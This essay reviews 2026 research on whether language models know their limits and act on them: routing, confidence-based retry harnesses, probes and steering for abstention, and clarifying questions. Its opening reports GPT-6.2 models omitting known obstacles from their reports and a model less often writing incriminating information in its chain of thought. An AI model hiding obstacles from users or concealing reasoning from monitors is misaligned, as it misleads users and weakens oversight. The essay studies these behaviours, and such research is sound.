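In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that, in two of its tests, the two new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "Blocker Deception". In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the card's safety overview as finding that both models performed much like their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit "known obstacles" from their reports.

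Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, cites a news report that Astra was twice as likely to hide coding failures, and points out that the headline doesn't give the basis for comparison. Without a baseline rate, the doubling could mean a rise from 1% to 2% or from 40% to 80%.

If the word "known" is accurate, these omissions are like that of the agent that left March out of its total without saying so. The models had noticed the obstacle, and they failed at the last of the four links, between what a model concludes and what it tells the user. This doesn't show that they also handled the obstacle badly, because an agent that can't find a file may be right to finish the rest of the task, as long as it says what it left out.

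OpenAI also found that adding instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. A model can't report an obstacle it hasn't detected, so in at least some cases the model must have been able to detect the obstacle. But the improvement doesn't prove that the model had already noticed every problem it left out, because an instruction to report problems may also make a model look for them more carefully, as may have happened with the system prompt in AbstentionBench.

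If the trace mentioned the missing file and the final report didn't, that could show that the model had noticed the problem and left it out of the report. A trace that doesn't mention the file is much harder to interpret, because a model might notice an obstacle without mentioning it in either the trace or the report. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought.

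An agent's actions can be better evidence than its words of whether it noticed a warning sign. If it gets an error about a missing file, searches two other folders and then writes a substitute file, it has registered the obstacle, whatever its trace contains. If it moves on to the next step, it may have missed the error or ignored it, and neither its trace nor its report can show which.

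## Letting an outside rule act on the model's own confidence

When a model doesn't act on its doubts, software around it can make the decision instead. Two systems from 2026 do this without access to hidden states, so developers could use them with commercial models. One, part of the MIRROR benchmark, takes tasks away from a model in subjects where it has tested badly. The other asks Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rate its chances of solving a problem once before it starts and to rate its answer after each attempt, then uses the ratings to decide whether the model should try again.

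Both systems improved results, and their creators conclude that the models had more information about their limits than their behaviour showed. That conclusion doesn't follow for MIRROR, because its router never uses the model's confidence. The evidence from Claude supports it better, although extra attempts may explain much of the gain.

### Four conditions and one large drop

*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) measured the accuracy of 16 models on 5,000 questions in eight areas, such as arithmetic, spatial reasoning and social reasoning. An area counted as weak for a model if the model's accuracy there was below its own median. The models then worked on 597 agent tasks, each with two parts that drew on different areas. Where the set-up allowed it, a model could answer a part itself, use a tool or hand it over.

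The main measure is the confident failure rate, which covers only the parts in a model's weak areas:

confident failure rate = (parts the model answered itself and got wrong) / (all parts in its weak areas)

If a model has 100 such parts, answers 80 of them and gets 60 wrong, its rate is 0.60.

| What the model gets | Confident failure rate |
|---|---|
| No information about itself | 0.600 |
| Its own scores from the first test | 0.605 |
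| Its scores and an instruction to act on them | 0.514 |
| No choice: software routes tasks according to its scores | 0.143 |

Showing the models their scores made no difference. Wang concludes that only the outside constraint works, but the instruction also lowered the rate by 14%, and by Wang's own test, that drop is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Some of the published figures don't agree. A fall from 0.600 to 0.143 is a reduction of 76%, but a table comparing MIRROR with earlier benchmarks lists 62%. The 62% matches another pair of figures in the paper (562 silent failures per 1,000 tasks without routing and 214 with it), which may be left over from an earlier analysis. In a sensitivity check that uses the main definition of a weak area, the reduction is only 53%. Wang also states that the highest failure rate without routing was 0.937, but the main results list 1.000 for DeepSeek-V3.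 The 16 entries in those results average 0.655, not 0.600. Every version shows a large fall in failures.

### What the router gives away

Much of the fall in confident failures follows from the definition, because a task that the router hands over can't count as one, whatever the model would have answered. A router that hands over every task in the weak areas must therefore score zero, as it does in one of Wang's analyses. A router with no information about the model could get the same score by handing over everything.

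The rule also hands over some tasks that the model would have got right. By Wang's count, these needless handovers were 38.7% of the total. The table shows the tradeoff across all the task parts, including strong areas. Its figures are averages over 11 models, and the last two columns are calculated from the published ones.

| Condition | Handed over | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly | Accuracy of answers given |
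|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 10.2% | 32.4% | 57.4% | 36% |
| Own scores | 15.3% | 31.0% | 53.7% | 37% |
| Scores and instruction | 23.5% | 28.8% | 47.7% | 38% |
| Routing | 54.3% | 21.0% | 24.7% | 46% |

Out of every 100 parts, routing removed about 33 wrong answers and 11 right ones. Removing the same number at random would have taken out about 28 wrong and 16 right. So the router picked out wrong answers better than chance, but most of its effect came from handing over more than half of the work. More than half of the models' remaining answers were still wrong.

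The benefit of routing depends on how often the tool or person who receives a task gets it right. In the most favourable case, where they always do, overall success rises from 42.6% to 75.3%. But Wang checked 540 handed-over parts and found that only 50.2% came back correct. At that rate, routing raises success from 37.3% to 47.5%, while handing over everything would give 50.2% if the helpers did equally well on all the tasks. On these figures, routing improves success whenever the helper gets more than about 29% of the handed-over parts right, which is roughly the share the model would have got right itself. Such an improvement shows the value of a stronger helper but is weak evidence of self-knowledge.

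### A router that ignores the model's confidence

The router uses accuracy that Wang measured in advance for each area. It treats all arithmetic questions alike, even if the model is certain about one and unsure about another. So the success of routing can't show that the models had a usable sense of their own limits.

The other evidence for such a sense is thin. The measure that gives MIRROR its name is the absolute difference between a model's accuracy when it answers normally and its accuracy when it also bets points on the answer. Wang reads the positive gap in every model as overconfidence, but an absolute difference can't be negative, and it doesn't show whether the model bet less on the answers it got wrong. A better check is whether different signs of doubt, such as low bets, skipped questions and hedging, appear on the same questions. In the eight models with enough data, the average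 rank correlation among five such signs ranged from −0.06 to 0.36.

A more relevant test, in an appendix, replaces the router with rules that judge each answer separately. Each rule hands over the same share of tasks as the router, 48.4%. A rule based on the model's confidence lowered the rate of confident failures by 49.8%, and correcting that confidence for miscalibration raised the reduction to 52.1%. But handing over 48.4% of tasks at random would lower the rate by about 48%, so in this test confidence was hardly better than chance. Confidence did somewhat better when the models had no tools, lowering the rate by 56.0% with 48.6% of tasks handed over.

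Wang treats the comparison as a win for routing by area, which brought the rate to zero. But the rate doesn't count failures in strong areas, so the comparison favors that method. If a confidence rule uses a handover to catch one of those failures, its rate doesn't improve and it has one fewer handover left for the weak areas.

Stated confidence was also a weak basis for handovers in healthcare. In *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (2026), five models handled healthcare workflows and had to recognise when to escalate a case. Their average stated confidence was between 0.83 and 0.95 and was nearly the same for right and wrong decisions. A rule that used only this confidence, tuned on separate data, changed none of the models' actions. Indicators of the workflow's state worked without the confidence scores.

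On this evidence, the failures in MIRROR may be due as much to poor monitoring as to poor control. The condition in which models saw their scores is better evidence about control, because the models received better information than they could probably have produced themselves and their rate of confident failures still didn't fall.

### A rule that reads the model's ratings

*LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (Cao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) presents a "metacognitive harness", a system that depends on what the model reports about itself. It uses two terms from Nelson and Narens: "feeling of knowing", which here means a rating before the first attempt, and "judgement of learning", here confidence in a finished answer.

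1. The model looks at the problem and rates from 0 to 1 whether it feels it knows the answer. The prompt forbids any calculation.
2. It solves the problem, then rates its answer from 0 to 1 and gives a reason for the rating.
3. A small classifier takes the two ratings and decides whether to trust the answer. If it does, the harness returns the answer.
4. Otherwise the model tries again, up to four times in all. It sees its earlier answers, ratings and reasons, but not its earlier reasoning, and the prompt tells it to use a different method.
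5. If there are several attempts, a fresh copy of the model reads the reasoning and answers in random order, without the ratings, and picks one attempt. It can't write a new answer.

The classifier is a support vector machine, which fits a boundary between two groups of points. Cao and colleagues trained it on 100 other problems for which they knew whether the model's answer was right, so it learns how that model's confidence ratings relate to its accuracy. A rating of 0.8 might go with 80% accuracy in one model and 30% in another.

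In one example, the model had to name the present-day Vietnamese province where the Ming general Mu Sheng suffered his first major defeat. It rated its confidence at 0.30 before its first attempt and 0.18 after it. It used all four attempts, naming a different province each time, and the fresh copy correctly picked the second, Nam Dinh. On an easy programming problem, the model's confidence was also 0.30 before the first attempt but rose to 0.99 after it, so the harness stopped there with a correct program.

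Cao and colleagues ran the harness on 1,859 problems from three benchmarks: HLE-Verified (expert-level science and maths), LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) and R-Bench-V (reasoning about images).

| Method | Attempts per problem | Accuracy | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 1.0 | 48.3% | $0.29 |
| Model critiques and revises its answer | 1.5 | 52.4% | $0.45 |
| Model has to keep reasoning for longer | 1.0 | 51.5% | $0.67 |
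| Four attempts, separate reward model picks one | 4.0 | 49.8% | $1.32 |
| Four attempts, language model reads them all and gives the answer | 4.0 | 53.7% | $1.42 |
| Harness | 2.4 | 56.9% | $0.78 |

### How much comes from the ratings

Four attempts and a final reading, with no ratings, produce 5.3 of the 8.6 points that the harness gains. The remaining 3.3 points can't all be attributed to the ratings, because the harness also prompts the model to change its method and shows it its earlier answers. The harness's advantage over four plain attempts also varies: it was 4.6 points on the image problems, 3.0 on HLE-Verified and only 0.9 on programming. The harness does clearly achieve a better result than four attempts, at about half the cost.

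The result on HLE-Verified is a little puzzling. Accuracy rose from 48% to 60% with an average of 1.4 attempts per problem, so at most 40% of the problems got a second attempt. Those attempts included a correct answer for 64% of the problems, compared with 63% for four plain attempts on every problem. The retries may have been very effective, or the first attempts may already have been better than the plain run, which used a different procedure. The accuracy of the harness's first attempts on this benchmark would show which explanation is right.

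To separate the parts, Cao and colleagues tested variants of the harness on 100 problems.

| Variant | Accuracy | Attempts per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 44.0% | 1.0 |
| Full harness | 47.0% | 2.58 |
| Retries at random | 45.7% | 2.58 |
| Only the rating after each attempt | 45.0% | 2.83 |
| Only the rating before solving | 42.0% | 3.06 |
| Earlier reasoning shown in full | 40.0% | 3.09 |
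| Four attempts, highest-rated answer wins | 44.0% | 4.0 |

The most important comparison is with random retries, which use the same number of attempts but ignore the ratings. The full harness did 1.3 points better, or about one problem in a hundred, and even the overall gain here was only three problems. The harness's 95% confidence interval runs from 37% to 57%, which includes the result in every other row of the table. One hundred problems are far too few to prove that the gain doesn't come simply from more attempts, although Cao and colleagues read the results that way.

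Another result from the same test is much better evidence that the ratings contain information. First attempts were right 76.7% of the time when the harness accepted them, compared with 42.6% when the random rule stopped after one attempt, which is about the same as the overall accuracy. The ratings evidently helped identify answers worth trusting. It is less clear that they identified problems on which another attempt would help.

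Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, explains why the two come apart. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that the next attempt is the first to succeed, after *k* earlier ones, is

*p*(1 − *p*)^*k*

The chance that a first attempt fails and a second succeeds is 25% when *p* is 0.5 but under 5% when *p* is 0.05 or 0.95. Extra attempts therefore help most on moderately difficult problems, and a model that is rightly sure it can't solve a problem gains almost nothing from trying again. When Bae distributed attempts using low-compute estimates of difficulty, including ratings from a language model, the gain was at most 1.7 points on the hardest sets of problems. In the harness, though, accuracy on low-rated problems rose from 16% to 42%, while accuracy on the highest-rated ones fell from 67% to 64%.

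### A rating of the question or of the answer

In the last row of the ablation table, choosing the highest-rated of four answers did no better than taking a single attempt. The ratings hardly vary between attempts at the same problem (typical standard deviation 0.048), but they vary a good deal between problems (0.270). Cao and colleagues therefore hide the ratings from the copy that makes the final choice.

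One explanation is that Sonnet mostly rates how hard the question looks. Such ratings would be useful for routing, but they wouldn't show self-knowledge, because any competent reader could make them. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) tested this idea by asking 20 models whether they could solve each problem in six benchmarks. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which ones were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. When one model was confident and another wasn't, the confident one was hardly more likely to do better, after adjusting for differences in overall accuracy. A model's judgement predicted another model's success about as well as its own.

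Maths seemed to be an exception only because reasoning models tried to solve the problem when asked about their confidence. Moran and Whiting don't count this as self-knowledge, since the model has to do the task first. Their result is most relevant to the harness's rating before solving. The rating after an attempt wouldn't count as self-knowledge by their standard either, though it may be more useful for control.

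This could be tested by running the harness for Sonnet with another model's ratings of the problems. If the harness worked just as well, the ratings would reflect an estimate of difficulty that the two models share. If accuracy fell, Sonnet's own ratings would contain something specific to Sonnet.

### People and models on the same tasks

*MetaLoop*, a benchmark by Petrova, Burden and Wynne from the research platform Prolific, tested 12 models and 460 people on seven tasks. Most of the models produced usable confidence but didn't act on it suitably, and only one combined good calibration with sensible betting. People also showed a gap between monitoring and control, but they were too averse to losses, whereas the models were overconfident. People's only clear advantage was in noticing when a question needed clarification, a skill needed for problems with missing information. Petrova and colleagues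 had published only a summary without scores, so the size of these differences is unknown.

Wang also reports a pilot in which 20 people had no confident failures. But they got nearly everything right in the first test, so they had few weaknesses to manage.

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) adapts tests from human psychology and applies them to 20 models, with no human participants. After each answer, the model could keep it or withdraw it. The score is the share of wrong answers withdrawn minus the share of right answers withdrawn, so a model that withdraws half of its wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones scores 40 points. Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average, 39.4 points. Five models, four of them versions of Gemini, kept almost all their answers, right or wrong. DeepSeek R1 withdrew more than 90% of its answers, although nearly all were correct.

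In another task, models could answer directly, ask for a hint and have the credit halved, or decline and receive a quarter of the credit. Sonnet answered directly 98.6% of the time, and Cacioli interprets this as a sign that the model monitors its answers without regulating its behaviour in advance. However, Sonnet earned 91% of the available credit. Answering directly is the best choice whenever the chance of being right is above one half, so asking for more hints may not have improved its score much.

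### What the harness shows about the model

The accepted first attempts are good evidence that Sonnet's ratings contain usable information about its errors. The evidence that Sonnet fails to use this information on its own is weaker. Cao and colleagues base that claim on reasoning length, which didn't consistently depend on confidence across nine models. But the Claude models often reasoned more briefly when their confidence was high, so Sonnet is not the best example of the failure in the paper's title. Ackerman, whose games don't rely on self-reports, likewise found that newer models make some use of their own confidence.

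The harness also uses information that Sonnet doesn't have, the 100 graded answers used to train the classifier to interpret the ratings. This matters most for models whose ratings separate right from wrong answers but are far too high. Gemini 3 Flash is probably one of them. In tests by Cao and colleagues, its ratings before solving had an AUROC of 0.818, better than Sonnet's ratings after solving (0.745), but its calibration was very poor. In Cacioli's battery, the same model kept nearly all of its answers and was no more likely to withdraw the wrong ones. Its ratings may never fall low enough to make it withdraw anything, but an outside rule can set a higher threshold. Cao and colleagues did not test this, because they ran the full harness only on Sonnet, the one model of the nine that passed all their checks.

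Sonnet also had no opportunity to make the harness's decision itself, because in an ordinary run it can't discard its reasoning and start again with a note of what seemed doubtful. Researchers could describe the fitted rule to Sonnet and let it choose between accepting and retrying. If it chose as the software does, the gap would come from a missing opportunity and a badly placed threshold. If it kept accepting answers it had just rated as doubtful, the gap would come from a failure of control.

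The harness has no option to withhold an answer. If a problem has a missing premise, all four attempts might get low ratings, and the final step would still have to pick one. This is another case of forced report, here imposed by the software. Since the ratings are more useful for identifying answers to trust than for improving results through retries, it would probably be better to use them to decide whether to withhold an answer after the last attempt.

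## Probes as a switch for abstaining or asking a question

The MIRROR router relied on test scores and the Claude harness on stated ratings. With an open model, a program can instead use a probe to read the hidden states before the model answers. If the probe's score is high enough, the program makes the model abstain or ask for the missing information. Liu and colleagues did this during maths reasoning. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues tried it on other kinds of question and in conversations in *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026). Their probes detected most of the moments when information was missing, but using them to make the model abstain or ask didn't reliably work better than a simple prompt.

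### Three reasons why a question has no answer

Kamiński and colleagues sort unanswerable questions by their "ground", meaning the reason why no answer is available.

| Ground | Example | Datasets |
|---|---|---|
| The question leaves something out | A maths problem that lacks a quantity | SUM, UMWP |
| The passage leaves something out | A passage says that Norman architecture came before Early Gothic, and the question is what came after Early Gothic | SQuAD 2.0, MuSiQue |
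| Nobody knows | Did we invent maths or discover it? | SelfAware, KUQ |

Linear probes were trained on six open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Ministral and Granite families. The probes read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. When training and test questions came from the same dataset, the probes' average AUROC for each model was between 0.94 and 0.98.

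This helps answer the objection that the probes of Liu and colleagues might only have detected doubt already in the trace. Kamiński and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one of the reasoning models from that study, and got an AUROC of 0.871 on SUM, apparently with the same prompt-only method. If they did use that method, most of the signal is present before the reasoning begins.

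The maths and passage probes also picked up more than vocabulary. For comparison, the researchers trained a bag-of-words classifier, which counts the words in a text, gives more weight to rare ones and ignores their order. Its AUROC on SUM was only 0.24. It probably fell below chance because each unanswerable problem has an answerable twin with nearly the same words, so a classifier trained on one twin tends to give the other the same, wrong label.

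The researchers tested each probe, without retraining it, on the other datasets. AUROCs were 0.77 to 0.97 between the two maths datasets and 0.77 to 0.90 between the two passage datasets. AUROCs between maths and SQuAD 2.0 ranged from 0.66 to 0.94 with one choice of layer and from 0.38 to 0.94 with another, so transfer between maths and passage datasets is much less dependable.

Probes trained on SelfAware, whose unanswerable questions have no known answer, scored about 0.995 on SelfAware but only 0.46 to 0.57 on SUM. This could mean that models represent questions with no known answer separately from questions with missing information. However, SelfAware's answerable questions come from collections of factual questions and its unanswerable ones come from elsewhere. A bag-of-words classifier can tell the two apart with an AUROC of 0.94, so the probes may have learned to recognise a question's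 genre.

When Kamiński and colleagues removed the part of the hidden states that word counts could predict, transfer from SelfAware to SUM rose to between 0.77 and 0.80 in three models but stayed between 0.53 and 0.63 in the others. Changing the layer or rescaling the hidden states also made the separation disappear in some models. They conclude that the question is unresolved, which is as much as these results support.

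### A direction that affects abstention

Those results are correlational, because Kamiński and colleagues planned a steering test but didn't run it. For questions about passages, *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (Lavi, Milo and Geva, 2025) had already provided causal evidence from Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B.

They averaged the hidden states for unanswerable questions and subtracted the average for answerable ones. This gave one candidate direction for each layer and each of several token positions. The prompt told the model to reply "unanswerable" if the passage didn't contain the answer, so Lavi and colleagues added each candidate to the hidden states and measured

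score = average of log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

where *p* is the probability that the next token is "un", the first token of "unanswerable". They kept the candidate with the highest score. To classify a new question, they took the dot product of its hidden state *h* with this direction, scaled to unit length, and compared the result with a threshold.

Adding the direction at full strength made the models abstain on 96.8% of unanswerable questions, but also on 95.2% of answerable ones. Subtracting it lowered these rates to 19.4% and 2.0%. The direction therefore works like a threshold for answering. It changes how often the models abstain, but adding it at full strength doesn't make them better at choosing which questions to decline.

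Lavi and colleagues chose the direction for its power to produce the word "unanswerable", so its effect on abstention is unsurprising. The more informative result is that the same direction also separated answerable from unanswerable questions well, with average F1 scores of 84% for Llama and 82% for Gemma on the datasets it came from. One direction therefore both carries information about answerability and can change the decision, a link missing from the study of unanswerable maths problems. As with other steering experiments, this doesn't show that the models rely on the direction when they aren't being steered.

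Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) extended this to a reasoning model, Qwen3-4B in thinking mode, in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*. They used pairs of questions that differ in one phrase. For example, "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is ambiguous, but adding "2006" before "film" makes it clear. In other pairs, they replaced a real name with a fictional one, so the model couldn't know the answer. Adding the direction from either type of pair in the middle layers increased abstention on questions of the same type, and also on answerable ones.

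One question asked when "the bill" about the Pledge of Allegiance was introduced, without saying which bill. The model settled on 1940 in its trace and gave that as its answer. With the ambiguity direction added, it noted in its trace that there had been several pieces of legislation, then asked which one the user meant. Steering changed both the expressed doubt and the decision, so this case doesn't show whether steering would help a model that already expresses doubt but answers anyway.

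The directions for ambiguity and missing knowledge had a cosine similarity of 0.16, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Two random directions in a space of 2,560 dimensions usually have a similarity within 0.04 of zero, so these two overlap only slightly, though more than expected by chance. Subtracting the ambiguity direction also reduced abstention on questions about fictional names. This suggests that the models abstain partly through the same mechanism in both cases, even if they detect ambiguity and missing knowledge differently.

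### One threshold for every kind of question

A direction can transfer to a new dataset even if its threshold doesn't. Lavi and colleagues applied a direction and threshold from SQuAD 2.0 to MuSiQue with Llama, and caught 97.9% of the unanswerable questions but classified only 16.4% of the answerable ones correctly. Both figures were about 77% after they reset the threshold on MuSiQue data, because the direction already ranked the questions reasonably well.

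Luo, He and Qin (2026), in *You Only Pass Once*, report smaller losses. They tested a similar direction in Qwen2.5-7B on four question-answering datasets. Its accuracy fell by less than 3 percentage points, from 83%, when they used it on a dataset it wasn't derived from. It also outperformed asking the model whether its context was sufficient.

The gate that Kamiński and colleagues built converts the probe's raw score *s* into a probability:

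*p* = σ(*as* + *b*)

They fitted *a* and *b* on held-out data using Platt scaling. The gate activates when *p* is at least 0.5. For a single question, it then replaces the model's answer with a fixed statement of abstention. They trained the probe for each ground on questions about the other grounds, so it had to transfer to a ground it hadn't been trained on.

Correct behaviour in this test means declining an unanswerable question or answering an answerable one correctly.

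| Condition | Qwen3.5 9B | Granite 4.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 37.8% | 37.8% | 42.7% | 31.5% |
| Probe gate | 58.9% | 52.5% | 60.9% | 51.5% |
| One-line prompt to abstain | 63.6% | 61.1% | 66.3% | 58.2% |

The gate helped in every model, but the prompt helped more. In Qwen and Granite the gate fired on 94% to 99% of the maths problems and on none of the SQuAD questions, so it separated datasets far more than it separated individual questions. Qwen's gate stopped 64% of the answerable questions. Its ranking within each dataset was usually better than chance. Kamiński and colleagues calculate that a perfect detector would have beaten the prompt with the same number of abstentions.

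The prompt's success also suggests that these models could use some internal signal once the prompt allowed them to abstain, as in the system-prompt experiment in AbstentionBench.

### When a conversation has said enough

People often reveal what they want over several messages, so a useful switch has to detect when a conversation contains enough information. Kamiński and colleagues built 423 conversations in which the user gives one detail of a task per turn. The tasks were maths problems, short Python functions and sentences to write from data. Each turn has a label for whether the details so far are sufficient.

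Probes trained on single questions failed on multi-turn conversations. In the middle and late layers, where probes normally work best, their AUROCs were between 0.20 and 0.55 for three of the four models tested. They usually classified a conversation as complete one or two turns too early. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) found a similar error in models' behavior. The models detected that information was missing but underestimated how much, and they stopped asking questions before they had enough.

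New probes trained on conversations reached AUROCs of 0.925 to 0.935. But later turns are more likely to be complete, and a turn's position relative to the length of the conversation was enough to get an AUROC of 0.934. When the researchers compared only turns with the same turn number, the probes averaged 0.79 to 0.81, and a bag-of-words classifier using only the user's messages scored 0.79. The hidden states contain the information, but the text does too, so these probes are weak evidence that a model is monitoring whether it knows enough.

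In error detection, hidden states can add little to a strong baseline built from a model's outputs. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, found that adding them raised AUROC by only 0.004 on one type of task and 0.039 on another.

### Asking at the right moment

When the gate fires in a conversation, the model asks one clarifying question. A simulated user replies with whichever unrevealed detail answers it. In one task, the model has to work out how much Maria raises if she bakes 6 trays of 12 muffins, donates a quarter and sells the rest for $2 each.

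| Turn | New detail | Gate's probability | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are 6 trays | 0.995 | Asks how many muffins are on each |
| 2 | Each holds 12 | 0.793 | Asks for the price |
| 3 | Each muffin sells for $2 | 0.345 | Answers $144, too early |
| 4 | A quarter goes to charity | 0.403 | Corrects the answer to $108 |

The gate should have fired at turn 3, when the donation was still missing. Its probability then rose slightly at turn 4, even though the problem had become answerable. Overall, though, the gate detected missing information well. Between 74% and 88% of the turns on which it fired lacked information, compared with 54% to 58% for a gate that fired at random just as often. It fired on 68% to 90% of the incomplete turns.

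This table shows how often the conversations ended in success.

| Condition | Qwen3.5 9B | Granite 4.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 76.4% | 59.8% | 50.6% | 81.1% |
| Prompt to ask when unsure | 75.9% | 81.1% | 45.9% | 76.6% |
| Recap of the user's messages | 83.7% | 82.5% | 63.1% | 85.6% |
| Probe gate | 69.3% | 68.1% | 58.4% | 85.3% |
| Gate given the true labels | 72.1% | 68.1% | 66.0% | 86.1% |
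| Random gate | 51.0% | 53.7% | 30.0% | 58.4% |
| Gate that asks until every detail is out | 82.0% | 71.9% | 75.4% | 91.5% |

The probe gate did significantly better than no intervention in two models, significantly worse in Qwen and about the same in Ministral. It never beat the recap, which repeats all the user's messages before the model gives its final answer.

Kamiński and colleagues attribute most of the remaining problem to how models use clarifications. Their main evidence is that the gate with the true labels, which made no detection errors, gained at most 8 points over the probe gate. Even with perfect detection, Qwen did worse than when it was never made to ask. The recap's success is consistent with this explanation, since the recap adds no information and only helps the model combine what it already has.

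The benchmark's design also explains part of the result. The user eventually supplies the scripted details whether or not the model asks for them, as happened with Maria's donation. Answering too early therefore does little harm, because the model can correct itself later, and asking yields little information that the user wouldn't have given anyway. A real user might leave with the early answer of $144. The gate could be worth more then, but this experiment doesn't measure how much more.

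In all four models, the gate that kept the model asking until the user had given every detail did better than the gate that used the true labels. Some details that the labels treat as optional may therefore have been useful. But asking until every detail is given isn't a practical rule, because it requires knowing in advance how many details the user has.

Su and Healey (2026) reached a similar conclusion with financial questions in *Clarification Is Not Enough*. They trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on example conversations. Before training, the models almost never asked for clarification when a question was ambiguous; afterward, they asked about 70% of the time. Even when they made the right choice between asking and answering, only 28% of one model's final answers to ambiguous questions were correct, and 18% of the other's. Some of these failures probably occurred because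 the model asked the wrong question and the simulated user gave no useful reply.

*What Am I Missing?* (2026) trains a probe to predict whether the model will be correct after asking a particular question, and uses the prediction to decide whether to ask it. This comes closer to measuring the benefit of asking than detecting missing information does.

### Uncertain errors and confident errors

In most of the cases so far, the question or passage lacked information the model needed. A model can also be wrong about an ordinary fact. A switch can help then only if something distinguishes the wrong answer from a right one. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this on 4,000 factual questions from PopQA, using a prompt that allowed "I don't know" as an answer.

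For each question, the model gave its most probable answer and five randomly sampled answers. When all six were wrong, the error counted as confident if at least four samples matched the most probable answer, and as uncertain if at most two did. For example, the error is confident if the most probable answer and four samples name the same wrong author and the fifth sample names a different wrong author.

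Sadeghi and Becker then steered the models towards "unknown". The steering direction was the average hidden state for questions with no correct answer among the six, minus the average for questions with at least one. They matched the random direction to this one so that both changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by a similar amount. The table shows the increase in abstention, in percentage points.

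| Original answer | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain error | 44 | 30 | 18 |
| Uncertain error, random direction | 7 | 9 | 1 |
| Confident error | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Correct answer | 7 | 3 | 1 |

The models abstained on their confident errors about as rarely as on their correct answers. This limits what better control can do, because a confidence threshold high enough to remove those errors will also remove many correct answers. Confident errors outnumbered uncertain ones by 259 to 180 in Llama and 576 to 328 in Gemma, so many of the errors that remained after the models could say "I don't know" could not be removed without that loss.

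The number of correct answers lost also varied widely. In Llama, steering turned about 80 uncertain errors and 13 confident errors into abstentions, but it removed 63 correct answers. In Gemma, it removed about 72 errors of both kinds combined and only 5 correct answers.

Steering only the questions that a probe flags can reduce this loss of correct answers. In Qwen, this gate kept 84% of the gain on uncertain errors with 29% of the loss. That met the preset standard of at least 80% of the gain with at most half the loss, but the probe gate did not meet it in Llama or Gemma. A gate based on the spread of probabilities for the answer's first token met the standard only in Llama, so neither gate was consistently better.

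Steering rarely produced correct answers. It corrected 3% to 11% of the errors for which at least one of the five samples had been right, compared with 6% to 9% for steering in a random direction.

The limit may be slightly less strict than it appears from these figures. The model had already abstained on between 68% and 92% of the questions used for the "no correct answer" average. The direction therefore mostly points towards questions the model already declines, and Sadeghi and Becker didn't test a direction built only from wrong answers.

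Other evidence suggests that some errors are hard to separate from knowledge. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes errors that draw on a learned association from errors that don't. A model may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often occur together, and the same association leads it to say correctly that he studied there. Cheang, Chan and colleagues sorted the errors by blocking attention to the person or thing in question and measuring how much the model's predictions changed.

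In Llama 3 8B, existing detectors separated errors not based on an association from correct answers with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93, but managed only 0.48 to 0.69 for errors based on one. Cheang and colleagues then trained models to refuse each kind of error while still answering the questions they got right. The models learned to refuse 82% of the errors without an association but only 33% of those with one. Errors based on an association aren't necessarily confident errors as Sadeghi and Becker define them, but the result suggests that even direct training works poorly when the model's internal states are similar for wrong and right answers.

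Some confident errors may still be repairable by other means. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, found that models can be highly certain of a wrong answer even when they know the right one. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, tested whether varying the wording, instructions and sampling settings could bring out that knowledge on factual questions that two models had got wrong. In 64% of cases, at least one variation produced the right answer. In only 4%, the model was wrong every time and never expressed uncertainty, even though one instruction invited it to say "I don't know".

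Detectors based on uncertainty missed half of that 4%, and the methods rarely corrected them. Detectors that read hidden states found errors of this kind better than detectors that relied on the model's words, so hidden states may contain information about them. The 64% are more promising. Many of them could look like confident errors when the same prompt is sampled five times, but a program that reworded the question might reveal the disagreement.

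## Rewarding a model for stopping when information is missing

Developers can train a model to stop when it finds that information is missing, instead of leaving a program to act on the model's doubt. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, by Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, does this with a reward that falls if the model keeps reasoning after noting the gap. Four small reasoning models trained this way abstained more often and wrote much shorter traces. But a simpler reward based only on the outcome raised abstention about as much, so the main benefit of the new reward was shorter reasoning.

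### How people handle the same questions

Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested people for comparison. They recruited 126 participants online and analysed the 83 who passed every part of an attention check. Half of the 24 questions were maths problems from QuestBench, a benchmark that makes school problems unanswerable by removing one quantity. The others were common-sense questions from AbstentionBench. Each person saw six questions, pressed a button marked "Answerable" or "Not definitively answerable", and then typed the answer or explained what was missing.

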